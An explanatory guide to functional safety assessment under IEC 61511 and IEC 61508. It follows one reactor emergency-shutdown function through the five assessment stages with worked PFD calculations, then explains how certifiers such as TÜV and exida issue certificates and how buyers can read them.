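The clarification meeting matters because a document that seems missing may be in another folder. The Association thinks projects do best if they know from the start what evidence the assessor will need and who has to produce it. However, a team may then write documents mainly to satisfy the assessor. Interviews help check for this, because an engineer who did the hazard study can usually explain its assumptions.

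### Acceptance, qualified acceptance and rejection

Nunns describes the three verdicts roughly as follows.

| Verdict | Evidence | What the project has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Sufficient | No remedial action |
| Qualified acceptance | Insufficient | Take remedial action, normally within a period agreed with the assessor |
| Rejection | Insufficient, with serious concerns about whether the system is functionally safe | Act urgently, then go through a reassessment |

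When the evidence is insufficient, the assessor chooses between qualified acceptance and rejection according to how worrying the shortfall is. A missing signature on the reactor's test plan would justify qualified acceptance. A valve that closes a second too late calls for rejection, because the function would not prevent the rupture.

Many cases are less clear. The 61508 Association says that judging whether a project has done enough against systematic failures is "highly subjective" and depends on the assessor's experience of industry best practice. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same documents. It helps if the report lists exactly what would change the verdict to acceptance, as Sammarco and Fries require. They make the supplier responsible for resolving every item.

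According to Nunns, many qualified acceptances happen because the client never formally reviewed and approved key documents. Clients may not understand their role, or the contract may be vague about who signs what. Poor safety requirements specifications are another common reason. The assessor then spends hours working out the safety functions from cause-and-effect charts, which show which signals trigger which shutdown actions. Often nobody can trace a function from the specification to its validation test. Other reasons include weak failure data for bought-in devices and doubts about the team's competence.

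Qualified acceptance does not necessarily mean that there is a dangerous fault. It lets the project continue and spares the assessor a dispute, but the open actions can then remain unfinished for months. IEC 61511 limits this delay by requiring confirmation, before the hazard is present, that the project has resolved the recommendations of earlier assessments. At the last assessment before start-up, the assessor should also specify which new actions the project must complete before any feed enters the reactor.

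The verdict is a recommendation, and the owner decides whether to start the plant. However, an owner who starts it despite a rejection would find it hard to explain after an accident why they ignored a written warning.

### When the project asks for advice

After a rejection, the engineers will probably ask the assessor what to do instead. Nunns notes that assessors can be drawn into discussing detailed corrective actions, costs and deadlines. Suppose the assessor suggests lowering the reactor's limit from 12 to 11 bar so that the valve closes in time, and the team does so. At the reassessment, the assessor has to judge their own idea and is poorly placed to look for problems with it. For example, if normal batches sometimes reach 11 bar, the valve will close needlessly and operators may start to bypass it.

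The IET's *What is independent safety assurance* treats safety advice as outside the independent assessor's role and warns that giving it may compromise independence. The assessor can still explain a finding, for example by stating that a valve must close before the pressure reaches 15 bar and what evidence would prove that it does. The designers then choose between a faster valve, a lower limit and a slower feed.

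This restraint has a drawback, particularly for small companies, where the assessor may be the only functional safety expert the team ever meets. If the team needs more help than an explanation of the finding, it can hire a second consultant for the redesign. If the assessor has already proposed a solution, somebody else should assess that part.

Nunns recommends that assessors follow a written code of conduct and make it clear to the project throughout the assessment. Under this code, they separate fact from opinion, match their rigour to the risk, keep inappropriate pressure from influencing their judgement, and give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. British assessors also have a voluntary professional code, the IET's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012). Assessors can refuse a request more easily by citing a published rule than on their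 own authority.

Under Nunns's code, assessors should also minimise disruption to projects and give safety due priority. These duties conflict when an assessor finds a serious fault a week before start-up. The assessment plan can name a senior manager outside the project to whom the assessor can take any resulting dispute.

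## The five assessment stages of IEC 61511, followed through one emergency shutdown function

IEC 61511 suggests holding an assessment at five points in a safety system's life. The company has to state in its safety plan which of them it will use. The table shows what assessors would ask about the reactor's feed valve at each stage.

| Stage | When | Main question at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the hazard study and the safety requirements specification | Does the specification ask for the right thing? |
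| 2 | After design | Will this transmitter, controller and valve meet the specification? |
| 3 | After installation and validation, before the hazard is present | Does the installed function work, and are the operators ready? |
| 4 | After experience of operation and maintenance | Do the assumptions behind the design still hold? |
| 5 | At a modification, or before decommissioning | How does the change affect the protection? |

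### Which stages are mandatory

Sources disagree on which stages are mandatory. *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (Keswick, 2019), a consultant's account of real assessments, lists stages 1 and 2 as recommended and stage 3 as required. exida's *Which FSAs do I have to perform* marks stages 3 and 4 as mandatory but tells owners to do all five.

Part of the confusion comes from the first edition of the standard, reprinted in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009). That edition required at least one assessment before the hazard was present and mentioned periodic assessments only in a note. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes the new duty to repeat assessments during operation as having a major impact on operators.

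Clause 5.2.6.1 of the 2016 edition settles most of the question:

- Under 5.2.6.1.4, the assessors must review all earlier phases that no previous assessment has covered.
- 5.2.6.1.5 lists what they must confirm before the hazard is present. The 61508 Association reads the same list as applying before a modification takes effect.
- 5.2.6.1.9 deals with the analysis of a modification's impact.
- 5.2.6.1.10 requires periodic assessments during operation.

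Stages 3 and 4 are therefore mandatory. The Association reads the standard as also requiring an assessment of each modification, although exida does not mark stage 5 as mandatory. An assessment before decommissioning looks like a recommendation, because decommissioning appears in the list of suggested stages. Stages 1 and 2 are optional as separate events, but an owner who skips them has to include what they cover in stage 3.

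IEC 61511:2026, which has since gone on sale, is a bundle of the existing parts, although its name suggests a new edition. IEC's shop dates the bundle 13 February, while the German publisher VDE gives 30 June. The part with the assessment rules is still the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The amendment, IEC (2017), corrects definitions, notes and some design clauses but does not change clause 5, so the 2016 assessment rules still apply.

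### Stage 1: the hazard study and the specification

Stage 1 should be complete before detailed design begins. The assessor receives the hazard study, the calculation behind the SIL, the security risk assessment, the safety requirements specification, the project's plans and evidence that its people are competent. Keswick estimates that this amounts to about ten key documents, plus drawings.

The assessor first checks where the numbers come from. The reactor's target PFD of 0.005 assumes that the pressure reaches 12 bar once in ten years. Suppose the hazard team reached that figure in two steps. A fault in the ordinary control system lets the pressure climb about once in two years, and in four cases out of five an operator hears an alarm and cuts the feed in time:

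0.5 per year × 0.2 = 0.1 per year.

If the alarm runs on the same control system, the fault that raises the pressure may also disable the alarm. The safety function would then face 0.5 demands per year, and its target PFD would be 0.001, five times stricter. exida reports that hazard teams make this mistake by counting the operator and the control system twice or by relying on protections that are not independent of each other. The reactor's alarm has its own transmitter and display, so the figure of 0.1 still applies.

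The 61508 Association wants the assessor to question the target as well, by asking whether one rupture in 2,000 years is reasonable by society's standards and why the company couldn't remove the hazard altogether, for example with a stronger vessel. A project team that starts from a given target has little reason to ask either question.

The security assessment is new in the 2016 edition, and Keswick has found projects without one. If an engineer can change the 12 bar limit from a laptop on the office network, anyone who breaks into that network can change it too.

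The specification then has to describe each function fully, including its safe state, its response time, how operators bypass and reset it, and how it responds to faults it detects in itself. According to the Association, assessors often find the specification incomplete. Typical gaps are the real demand rate, the speed of response and the criteria for success. For example, a closed valve may still leak. If the specification limits the leak, the designers need to provide a way to measure it without removing the valve.

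The specification requires the reactor valve to close within five seconds, but it does not give the process safety time, which here is the time the pressure takes to climb from 12 to 15 bar. Without it, nobody can tell whether five seconds is fast enough. Keswick found the same omission in real projects, where teams had assumed the response time was sufficient.

The assessor asks for the missing figure. The hazard team looks it up and finds the catalyst mistake from the earlier example, which leaves only three seconds. This time nobody has bought a valve yet. The project changes the limit to two seconds for the whole function, from when the pressure reaches 12 bar until the valve has closed, and continues.

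A PFD calculation would not have revealed this fault, because it gives the same result whether the valve takes two seconds or twenty.

### Stage 2: the design and the PFD calculation

By stage 2, the designers have chosen the devices, written the program and usually tested the system at the factory. The assessor reviews data sheets, drawings, program code, test records and the evidence that each device is suitable. Keswick adds about 15 key documents to those of stage 1, plus the factory test records.

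The PFD calculation belongs here. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that a device's own diagnostics do not detect, and T the time between proof tests. Just after a test, the device works. After t hours, the chance that it has failed without anyone noticing is about λt, and by the next test this has grown to λT. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the average chance of failure is about half the final value:

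PFD ≈ λT/2.

With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours. The failure rates come from the devices' certificates, and the assessor checks that the certified conditions match those at the reactor.

| Device | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | PFD with yearly tests | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00022 | 9% |
| Controller | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00004 | 2% |
| Valve | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00219 | 89% |
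| Whole function | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00245 | 100% |

The function fails if any one of the three devices fails, so its PFD is approximately the sum of theirs when the values are this small. The total of about 0.0025 is half the permitted 0.005, so the design passes. At 0.1 demands per year, this corresponds to one rupture in about 4,000 years.

The valve accounts for nearly all of the total, so a better valve or more frequent valve tests would improve it, while a second transmitter would make little difference.

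The formula assumes that every proof test finds every hidden failure and that the function is never out of service. Keswick's findings from actual projects include calculations that miss the required SIL under realistic conditions, so the assessor should check both assumptions.

If the yearly test finds only 90% of the valve's hidden failures and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the total rises to about 0.0044, which removes most of the margin.

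Bypass can have a larger effect. Technicians sometimes switch a safety function off for repair or testing while the plant keeps running. One day of bypass per year makes the function unavailable for 24 of 8,760 hours, which adds 0.0027 and brings the total to 0.0052, over the target. Derbyshire reports that the 2016 edition requires companies to set a maximum time in bypass and provide other protection during it. The assessor therefore accepts the design on condition that the plant tests the function every year and does not run the reactor in bypass without other protection.

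Other checks at this stage don't involve failure rates. The designers have calculated a response time of 1.8 seconds, of which the valve takes 1.5, so the function meets the new limit of two seconds. The assessor also compares the settings of the devices. Suppose every device works and both data sheets are correct, but the transmitter measures from 0 to 25 bar and the programmer assumed 0 to 20. The controller then reads a real pressure of 12 bar as 9.6 and closes the valve only when the real pressure reaches 15 bar, at which the vessel may rupture.

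Keswick found factory tests with no pass/fail criteria, and failed tests that nobody had repeated. In other cases nobody had recorded which version of the program was tested, so engineers could not tell whether the plant had received the same one. Some designers had mixed safety functions with ordinary ones in a single program. The company must then treat the whole program according to its highest SIL, and every minor change leads to costly new tests.

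### Stage 3: the last check before start-up

Stage 3 follows installation and validation, once the operating and maintenance procedures are written. The assessor examines the validation report, the records of the installed equipment and the preparations for running it. Keswick adds ten key documents and the validation records, and recommends that the assessor watch some of the tests on site.

According to the Association, project teams very often treat successful commissioning as validation and leave many aspects of performance untested. At the reactor, the commissioning engineers saw the valve close when the pressure signal passed 12 bar, and were satisfied. But the specification also limits the response time and the leak through the closed valve. The assessor finds a recorded response time of 1.8 seconds but no leak measurement, so the technicians have to go back and take one.

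The test record also has to identify the exact items tested, because without serial numbers an assessor could not tell from it whether somebody had replaced the valve after the test. The Bureau of Indian Standards text extends assessments to measuring instruments and their calibration. A gauge that shows 12 bar when the real pressure is 13 would make a function that acts too late look correct.

The assessor then reviews the procedure for future proof tests. If technicians test the function by feeding an electrical signal into the controller, they will not find a blocked pipe in front of the transmitter. The Association wants the procedure to start from an analysis of how each device can fail.

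Before the hazard is present, the assessors must confirm that:

- the company has done the hazard and risk assessment fully and correctly
- the project has implemented or resolved the recommendations from it that concern the safety system
- procedures for design changes exist, and the project has followed them properly
- the project has resolved the recommendations of earlier functional safety assessments
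- the design, construction and installation match the safety requirements specification, and the project has found and resolved any differences
- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures for the system are in place
- the validation plan is appropriate and the validation is complete
- employees have finished their training, and operating and maintenance staff have the information they need
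- plans or strategies for further assessments are in place.

This is the list in clause 5.2.6.1.5 as the Association gives it. The 2003 text required only confirmation that a hazard assessment had taken place. The words "fully and correctly" matter at the reactor because the company had done a hazard study, but with data for the wrong catalyst. The last item ties stage 3 to stage 4, since an owner who has no plan for checking the function during operation has not met the conditions for starting it.

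An assessment will almost always find something wrong, because the standard contains more than 590 sub-clauses and listed items. Keswick suggests dividing the findings into those that should stop the start-up and those that call for an improvement. The missing leak measurement should stop the start-up, because a leaking valve could keep feeding the reaction. A wrong revision number on a drawing may call only for an improvement, once a competent person has confirmed that the right revision would not have changed the test.

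### Stage 4: six years later

Engineers have a rule of thumb that a system takes 20 weeks to design and 20 months to implement, and then runs for 20 years. exida points out that, on that basis, a safety system spends over 90% of its life in operation. IEC 61511 requires periodic assessments during this time but, according to exida's *Measuring performance*, sets no interval. A conference abstract, *FSM, FSA-4 SIS Periodic Revalidation (5 years)* (2024), recommends an assessment every five years, together with the repeat of the hazard study.

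Suppose the reactor's owner holds the first stage 4 assessment after six years. The assessor reads proof test records, work orders, bypass logs and incident reports, and compares them with what the designers assumed.

The design relied on a proof test every year, so there should be six test records. There are two. A test requires the reactor to stop, and each time the production manager had a good reason to postpone it. The tests have slipped to every three years, or 26,280 hours:

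5.6 × 10⁻⁷ × 26,280 / 2 ≈ 0.0074.

The function's probability of failure on demand has risen to 0.0074, above its target of 0.005. A rupture is now expected about once in 1,400 years, but the company tolerates no more than one in 2,000. Because 0.0074 is still in the SIL 2 band, an assessor who checks only whether the function is SIL 2 would pass it.

The chance that the function has failed is also higher than the average at the end of each interval. Just before the test in the third year, it is about 0.015, and it is above 0.01, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band, for almost all of that year.

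The two passed tests provide almost no evidence about the failure rates, so the production manager could not use them to argue that the equipment is better than the designers thought. At the assumed rates, there is only about a 3% chance of a hidden failure in six years, so two passes were to be expected.

The owner can return to yearly tests or improve the valve. Testing every two years would give a PFD of 0.0049, which is just under the target but leaves no room for an imperfect test or an hour in bypass. Controlling the postponements would protect better. At the reactor, nobody who knew the calculation had seen the requests to postpone tests. Derbyshire reports that the 2016 edition requires procedures for reviewing postponements, which is sensible because a postponed test changes the PFD just as a worse valve would.

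Operating records can also cast doubt on the assumed rate at which the pressure reaches 12 bar. Suppose they showed that this had happened twice in the six years. At the assumed rate of once in ten years, that would happen by chance about 12% of the time, so it would not prove the rate wrong. The assessor should still ask what caused both events. If the true rate were once in three years, then even with yearly tests, a rupture would be expected about once in 1,200 years.

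In many plants, the assessor could not do these calculations. Keswick reports that poor procedures can leave records of tests and failures missing or severely lacking. Stage 4 assessments are also less common for systems that predate IEC 61511, which are the most likely to have drifted from their original assumptions.

### Stage 5: a higher feed rate

Although the suggested timing of stage 5 is after a modification, the Association says the assessment must start before work begins on site and can end only after the company has finished the work and validated the system again. A small change may need just one assessment. For a change that is complex, large or lasts longer than several months, the Association advises repeating the first three stages as 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3.

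Suppose the owner wants to feed the reactor faster without changing the safety function. At the higher feed rate, the pressure climbs from 12 to 15 bar in two seconds instead of three. The function needs 1.8 seconds, so the time margin shrinks from 1.2 seconds to 0.2, although the calculated PFD stays the same. The higher feed rate may also make high pressure more frequent.

The impact analysis that precedes a modification should reveal all this, and the assessor checks that it did. The engineers lower the limit from 12 to 11 bar, which gives the valve more time. This changes the program, so the 2016 edition requires a full validation and a proof test, according to Derbyshire. Before that edition, a proof test was enough. If the plant can't stop for a full validation, the assessor has to decide whether a partial one is sufficient for the risk.

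Operators often don't recognise that a change affects safety. The Association's examples include retuning a controller, fitting a different valve trim (the internal parts that control the flow) and having more people near the equipment. The number of people nearby can rise without any work on the reactor. If the company builds a workshop next door, it may decide to tolerate a rupture only once in 10,000 years. The target PFD then drops to 0.001, and the function's PFD of 0.0025 is too high.

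Before decommissioning, the assessor asks what else depends on the equipment. The controller that closes the feed valve may also protect a neighbouring tank. If technicians remove the controller along with the reactor, the tank loses that protection.

### Where incidents begin

The best-known evidence for starting early is the HSE analysis of control system incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the breakdown by primary cause for a sample of 34 incidents, shown in the table below. The last column adds the first assessment stage that could have caught each kind of mistake.

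| Primary cause | Share | Incidents, from the share | First stage that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 | 1 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 | 2 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 | 3 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 | 4 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 | 5 |

In 22 of the 34 incidents, the main cause was therefore already present at start-up. In the other 12, it came from later work, which no assessment before start-up could have examined.

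The figures were first published in 1995, and the second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) left the analysis of incidents unchanged. HSE maintains that the findings remain valid despite advances in technology. People in the field evidently agree, since IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) still counts the study among the most cited publications on functional safety.

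The sample is also small. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, the true share of specification errors could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. HSE chose case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so the sample may favour mistakes that are easy to recognise afterwards. The incidents involved control systems in general, not just safety functions, and happened before IEC 61511 existed.

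The study supports the claim that specification errors are common and serious, which agrees with what the Association, exida and Keswick report from more recent work. It can't support the stronger claim that 44% of failures today begin in the specification, but the weaker claim is enough to justify the cost of stage 1 on most projects.

### Why many owners do only stage 3

Many owners nevertheless plan a single assessment, just before start-up. According to the Association, they know that the standard requires an assessment before the hazard is present, and wrongly conclude that one at the last moment is enough. The 2003 edition encouraged this by naming stage 3 as the minimum. Derbyshire adds that the British regulator looks for evidence of a stage 3 assessment in its reviews before start-up, which gives owners another reason to focus on it.

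Poor planning also contributes. Keswick finds that many parties to a project do not understand the assessment well and leave it far too late. The timing of contracts probably makes this worse, because during the hazard study the owner may not yet have hired the contractor who will later arrange the assessment.

Waiting until stage 3 to bring in an assessor saves little work, because the assessor then has to review everything from the earlier stages too. By Keswick's estimates, this means about 35 key documents, plus drawings and test records. The Association even says the amount of work is the same however a company stages it. This is slightly optimistic, because every stage needs its own meetings and report, but those take little work compared with a redesign.

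The missing process safety time at the reactor shows how the cost of a fault grows.

| Stage at which the assessor finds it | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Correct the specification |
| 2 | Choose another valve, redo the calculations and repeat the factory test |
| 3 | Also replace the installed valve, repeat the validation and postpone the start-up |
| 4 | Stop a running plant to do all this, after years without effective protection |

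Stage 1 is by far the cheapest stage to find this fault, because correcting it takes a few hours and nobody has bought anything yet. By stage 4, the fault has also put safety at risk. At 0.1 demands per year, there is about a 45% chance that the pressure reaches 12 bar at least once in six years, and each time the valve would have closed too late.

A late assessment also puts more pressure on the assessor. A serious finding that would take the project an afternoon to resolve at stage 1 delays production at stage 3, when people on site want to hear that the problem is minor. The assessor may then list some mistakes as recommendations for later instead of requiring the project to fix them before startup.

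exida warns that an owner who starts with stage 2 may get a function that reduces the risk too little, which is dangerous, or more than necessary, which wastes money. At that stage, the assessor compares the design with a target from the hazard study that nobody independent has checked for mistakes.

exida sells assessments, and Keswick works as a consultant, so both have an interest in recommending more of them. Neither gives figures for the cost of late discovery. Their argument still holds up, because it depends mainly on the order in which a project spends its money, and the HSE study points the same way.

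Some projects can reasonably use fewer stages. If a contractor has already built the same function many times, a separate stage 2 may find very little that stage 3 would not. The case for dropping stage 1 is much weaker, because the same valve can still be used to protect a reactor with an unfamiliar catalyst. An owner who can afford only one assessment beyond the mandatory ones should hold it before the designers start work.

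## What TÜV, exida and other certifiers do, and how to read their certificates

IEC writes the functional safety standards but does not certify anything. In the foreword to the draft third edition of IEC 61508, it declines responsibility for the work of the independent bodies that do. IEC 61508 does not require a certificate, so it has no rules on what one should contain. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), anyone can issue a certificate on any topic, with or without evidence to support it.

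IEC runs certification systems for some other products. Hanlon, writing on IEC's blog, describes common rules under which certifiers from many countries assess one another. Intertek's *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) reports that IEC 61508 has no single scheme of this kind for products. Certifiers interpret the standard differently, and their certificates vary in content and depth.

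### Where the certifiers came from

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. German owners of steam boilers founded such associations in the nineteenth century to inspect their boilers and prevent explosions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's company profile *TÜV SÜD* dates that company to 1866, and the profile *TÜV Rheinland Group* dates TÜV Rheinland to 1872. Many of the associations later merged into competing private companies. exida counts three that certify functional safety: TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD. The phrase "TÜV approved" therefore means little unless the buyer knows which company gave the approval and what it covers.

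Functional safety certification began with safety controllers. William Goble, a co-founder of exida, recalls that in the 1990s only TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Product Service (now TÜV SÜD) did this work. Before IEC 61508 appeared, they used a German standard, VDE 0801.

exida grew out of one of these early projects. Goble was developing a safety controller for an American automation company, and Rainer Faller, a manager at TÜV Bayern, worked on its certification. As exida (2021) tells the story, Faller was impressed by the controller but thought it would fail unless Goble's team revised it. The two men left their jobs and founded exida in 2000. By June 2017 the company had certified more than 600 products.

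NTNU, a Norwegian university, also lists UL, the American company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, along with Baseefa, Sira and Risknowlogy.

Britain's CASS scheme is a published method that different certifiers can use. It breaks IEC 61508 into "targets of evaluation" (TOEs), each linking a requirement to the evidence an assessor should ask for. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* is meant to give assessors a shared interpretation, so the result depends less on who does the assessment. It covers SIL 3 only under certain conditions, such as independent oversight of the certifier, and does not fully cover SIL 4.

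### When a manufacturer needs a certificate

For most products, certification to IEC 61508 is voluntary. A plant owner can use an uncertified valve if there is enough evidence from earlier use. Rockwell Automation's *Must Devices Be Certified for Use in Safety Instrumented Systems?* explains that people ask for certificates anyway because IEC 61511 requires a reliability calculation, which needs failure rates. The owner's maintenance records may be the best source of these rates, but a certificate is easier to obtain.

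EU machinery law is stricter. The Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, lists higher-risk products, including logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people near a machine. Their manufacturers can check conformity themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet the law, and those standards cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for such assessments.

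Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body for six categories of product, even where harmonised standards exist. One category is safety components with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. The reactor is not a machine under the regulation. EU pressure equipment law covers its vessel and has separate rules on notified bodies.

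A certifier does not need to be a notified body to issue IEC 61508 certificates, though some are. For example, exida is a notified body for machinery, according to its *Certification*.

Certifiers sometimes make certification sound more necessary than it is. ISO 26262 allows carmakers to use their own independent staff for assessments, even at ASIL D, but TÜV Rheinland's *Functional Safety Product Assessments* presents the standard as requiring an external testing institute above a certain safety level.

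### Who checks the certifiers

The accreditation bodies that check certifiers include DAkkS in Germany, ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom. They use a different international standard for each kind of work.

| Standard | Work it covers | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products | A certificate for the pressure transmitter |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection | An inspection of the installed shutdown system |
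| ISO/IEC 17021 | Certifying management systems | A certificate for the contractor's management system |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifying persons | A certificate for the engineer who calculated the PFD |

Test laboratories have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17025. DAkkS has accredited TÜV Rheinland's functional safety division for product certification, inspection and testing, and ANAB has accredited exida for product certification and testing.

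Each accreditation has a limited scope. DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-11190-01-02* (2024) lists the standards, by edition, to which TÜV SÜD Rail may issue accredited certificates. The list includes parts 1 to 3 of IEC 61508 and part 1 of IEC 61511. It also includes the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 but not the 2023 edition, so a certificate that TÜV SÜD Rail issued to the 2023 edition in January 2024 would not have been covered by this accreditation.

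exida says that some accredited certifiers also issue certificates without following their accredited procedure, and that these certificates may not carry the accreditation body's logo. Buyers should therefore look for the logo on the certificate itself and not rely on the standards mentioned on a certifier's website. Risknowlogy's *Independent Certification Body*, for example, describes ISO/IEC 17024, 17065 and 17021 as the company's certification framework, but a company can work to a standard without being accredited to it.

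Accreditation adds a check but does not guarantee a good certificate. The 61508 Association notes that accreditation audits are occasional and only sample a certifier's work. It has also seen many good certificates from unaccredited bodies. IEC 61508 requires assessors to be competent but does not require them to be accredited.

### From concept review to surveillance

The reactor's pressure transmitter contains both electronics and software, so its certification involves every step.

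TÜV Rheinland starts with a concept inspection while the manufacturer is still writing the specification. For software, the 61508 Association reads the standard as requiring the assessor to be involved very early in development.

The next step is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). An engineer lists the ways each component can fail and works out how each failure affects the transmitter. For instance, if a short circuit drives the signal to an impossible value, the controller can recognise the fault. If the sensor drifts so that it shows 8 bar when the real pressure is 12 bar, the fault is dangerous and nothing reveals it before the next proof test.

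The engineer then adds up the failure rates in each group. Suppose the transmitter has these:

| Kind of failure | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Safe, such as a false high reading that closes the valve | 200 |
| Dangerous, but its own diagnostics detect it | 250 |
| Dangerous and undetected | 50 |

The last row is the 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in the reactor's PFD calculation. The table also gives the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that are either safe or detected:

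(200 + 250) / 500 = 90%.

For a complex device, IEC 61508 uses this fraction to limit the SIL. At 90%, one transmitter can serve in a SIL 2 function, but a SIL 3 function needs two, arranged so that either can trigger the shutdown.

None of this covers mistakes in the program, so the certifier also reviews how the manufacturer developed it. An informative annex reproduced by The 61508 Association accepts testing based largely on judgement at SIL 1 and SIL 2. It recommends objective criteria where available at SIL 3, such as how much of the program the tests have covered, and the highest rigour available at SIL 4, which may mean a formal proof.

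An exida engineer visits the manufacturer, reads its development procedures and interviews the people responsible about how they applied them to the product. The interviews can reveal, for example, that the manufacturer has a good review procedure on file but nobody used it for this product. If something is missing, exida issues a gap report.

The physical tests include heat, cold, vibration and electrical disturbance. For a valve, a certifier may also rely on a cycle test. In one that exida describes, more than 20 units open and close until 10% have failed. The number of cycles is then converted into a failure rate. This conversion is valid only if the valve wears out through movement.

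After the gaps are closed, a second exida assessor checks the evidence against every requirement, and one of the two assessors writes the report and the certificate. exida publishes both documents for products with a valid certificate. The 61508 Association says such reports are generally confidential, so buyers of other products may have to ask for them.

Certification should continue after the product goes on sale. exida periodically reviews design changes, failures in the field and changes to the manufacturer's procedures. Without this surveillance, an old certificate gives no assurance that the manufacturer still works as it did when the certifier visited.

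A manufacturer that also needs a formal functional safety assessment (FSA) should specify it in the contract. The 61508 Association has found that certifiers sometimes think they have provided a simple certification while the manufacturer believes it has received an FSA.

### Reading a certificate

A certificate is useful only together with the safety manual, in which the manufacturer explains how to install, use and test the device. IEC 61508 requires this manual, so a device that has a certificate but no manual does not comply with the standard.

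| Item | What to check |
|---|---|
| Product | The model, hardware version and software version match the device on order |
| Standard | The certificate covers every relevant part and gives the edition |
| Safety function | The certified function is the one the plant needs, such as closing the valve |
| Systematic capability | The rating from 1 to 4 is at least as high as the SIL of the function |
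| Failure rates | The rates assume similar use and a similar environment |
| Hardware fault tolerance | The number of faults the hardware can survive matches the planned arrangement |
| Conditions | The plant can meet the limits in the safety manual, including the test interval |
| Dates | The certificate has not expired and surveillance is up to date |
| Accreditation mark | The logo is on the certificate and the standard is within the certifier's scope |

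The entry for the standard can be correct even when the assessment has a serious gap. If the transmitter's maker asked the certifier to leave out part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, the certificate would still mention IEC 61508, although nobody had assessed the program that converts the sensor's signal into a pressure. The Association thinks the certifier should refuse to issue such a certificate and provide only a report.

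A hardware fault tolerance of zero means that a single fault can disable the function, as at the reactor, which has only one valve. A tolerance of one means that the function still works after any single fault. The device's maker can't determine the tolerance alone, because it depends on how many devices the plant installs and how it connects them.

Certificates may also contain codes for the route to compliance. For hardware, route 1H uses the safe failure fraction and route 2H relies on field data. For systematic failures, route 1S means the manufacturer followed the standard during development, 2S means it argues that the device is proven in use, and 3S means it assesses existing software.

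A certificate for valve controllers from Sira Certification Service shows how the numbers fit together. It gives a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for undetected dangerous failures and 7.07 × 10⁻⁸ for detected ones, with a proof test every 8,760 hours and eight hours for a repair. An undetected failure lasts half a year on average, plus the repair. A detected one lasts only as long as the repair:

PFD ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ × (4,380 + 8) + 7.07 × 10⁻⁸ × 8 ≈ 0.0000335.

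This is the PFD on the certificate, and it lies in the SIL 4 band. But the controller's overall capability is only SIL 3, because its systematic capability is 3. A buyer who looked only at the PFD would overrate the controller by one level. If the plant tested it every five years instead of every year, the PFD would be about five times higher.

The Association warns that nobody can predict failure rates to better than an order of magnitude, so the second decimal in 7.07 has no practical meaning.

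Experts disagree on how much data belongs on the certificate. Intertek wants it to include failure rates, PFD, fault tolerance and test assumptions. The 61508 Association prefers one or two pages with a reference to the safety manual, because the figures on a certificate often describe the best case. The Association's approach is safer for a programmable controller with many possible modules, since one set of figures can't represent every combination. Confusion is less likely with a simple valve. In either case, the engineer has to read the manual before using the figures.

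The supporting reports can be hard to read too. In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) called several exida reports "similarly impenetrable". Someone with fifteen years' practice replied that page two gives exactly what exida has certified.

### Why certified devices can make an unsafe function

The PFDs of a function's parts add up, so a function can fall in a lower SIL band than any of its devices. For example, a transmitter with a PFD of 0.004, a controller with 0.001 and a valve with 0.008 are each within the SIL 2 band, but their combined PFD is 0.013, which is only SIL 1.

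The same fault can also be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. *IEC 61508 Product Approvals*, an article by the safety consultant Summers, gives the example of the coil in a solenoid valve that controls the air supply to a larger valve. A burnt-out coil causes an unnecessary shutdown if the plant shuts down by cutting the power, but prevents a shutdown if the plant has to switch the power on. A certifier who doesn't know the wiring can't tell which failure rates to list as dangerous.

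Summers found that nearly all the analysis reports she reviewed assumed that a detected fault would raise an alarm and that an operator would then take over. This wouldn't work at the reactor, because the pressure climbs from 12 to 15 bar in three seconds. The designers could instead make the controller close the valve whenever the transmitter reports a fault. The plant would lose some production, but the response wouldn't depend on an operator's reaction time.

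### If the valve fails three times as often

With yearly tests and the valve's certified rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour, the reactor's function has a PFD of about 0.0025, against a target of 0.005.

Suppose valves of this model fail three times as often in the field, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The valve's own PFD becomes 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0066. Adding the transmitter and the controller gives about 0.0068, so the function misses its target. The company can expect a rupture about once in 1,500 years, but it tolerates no more than one in 2,000 years. To return to the target, it would have to test the function about every eight months.

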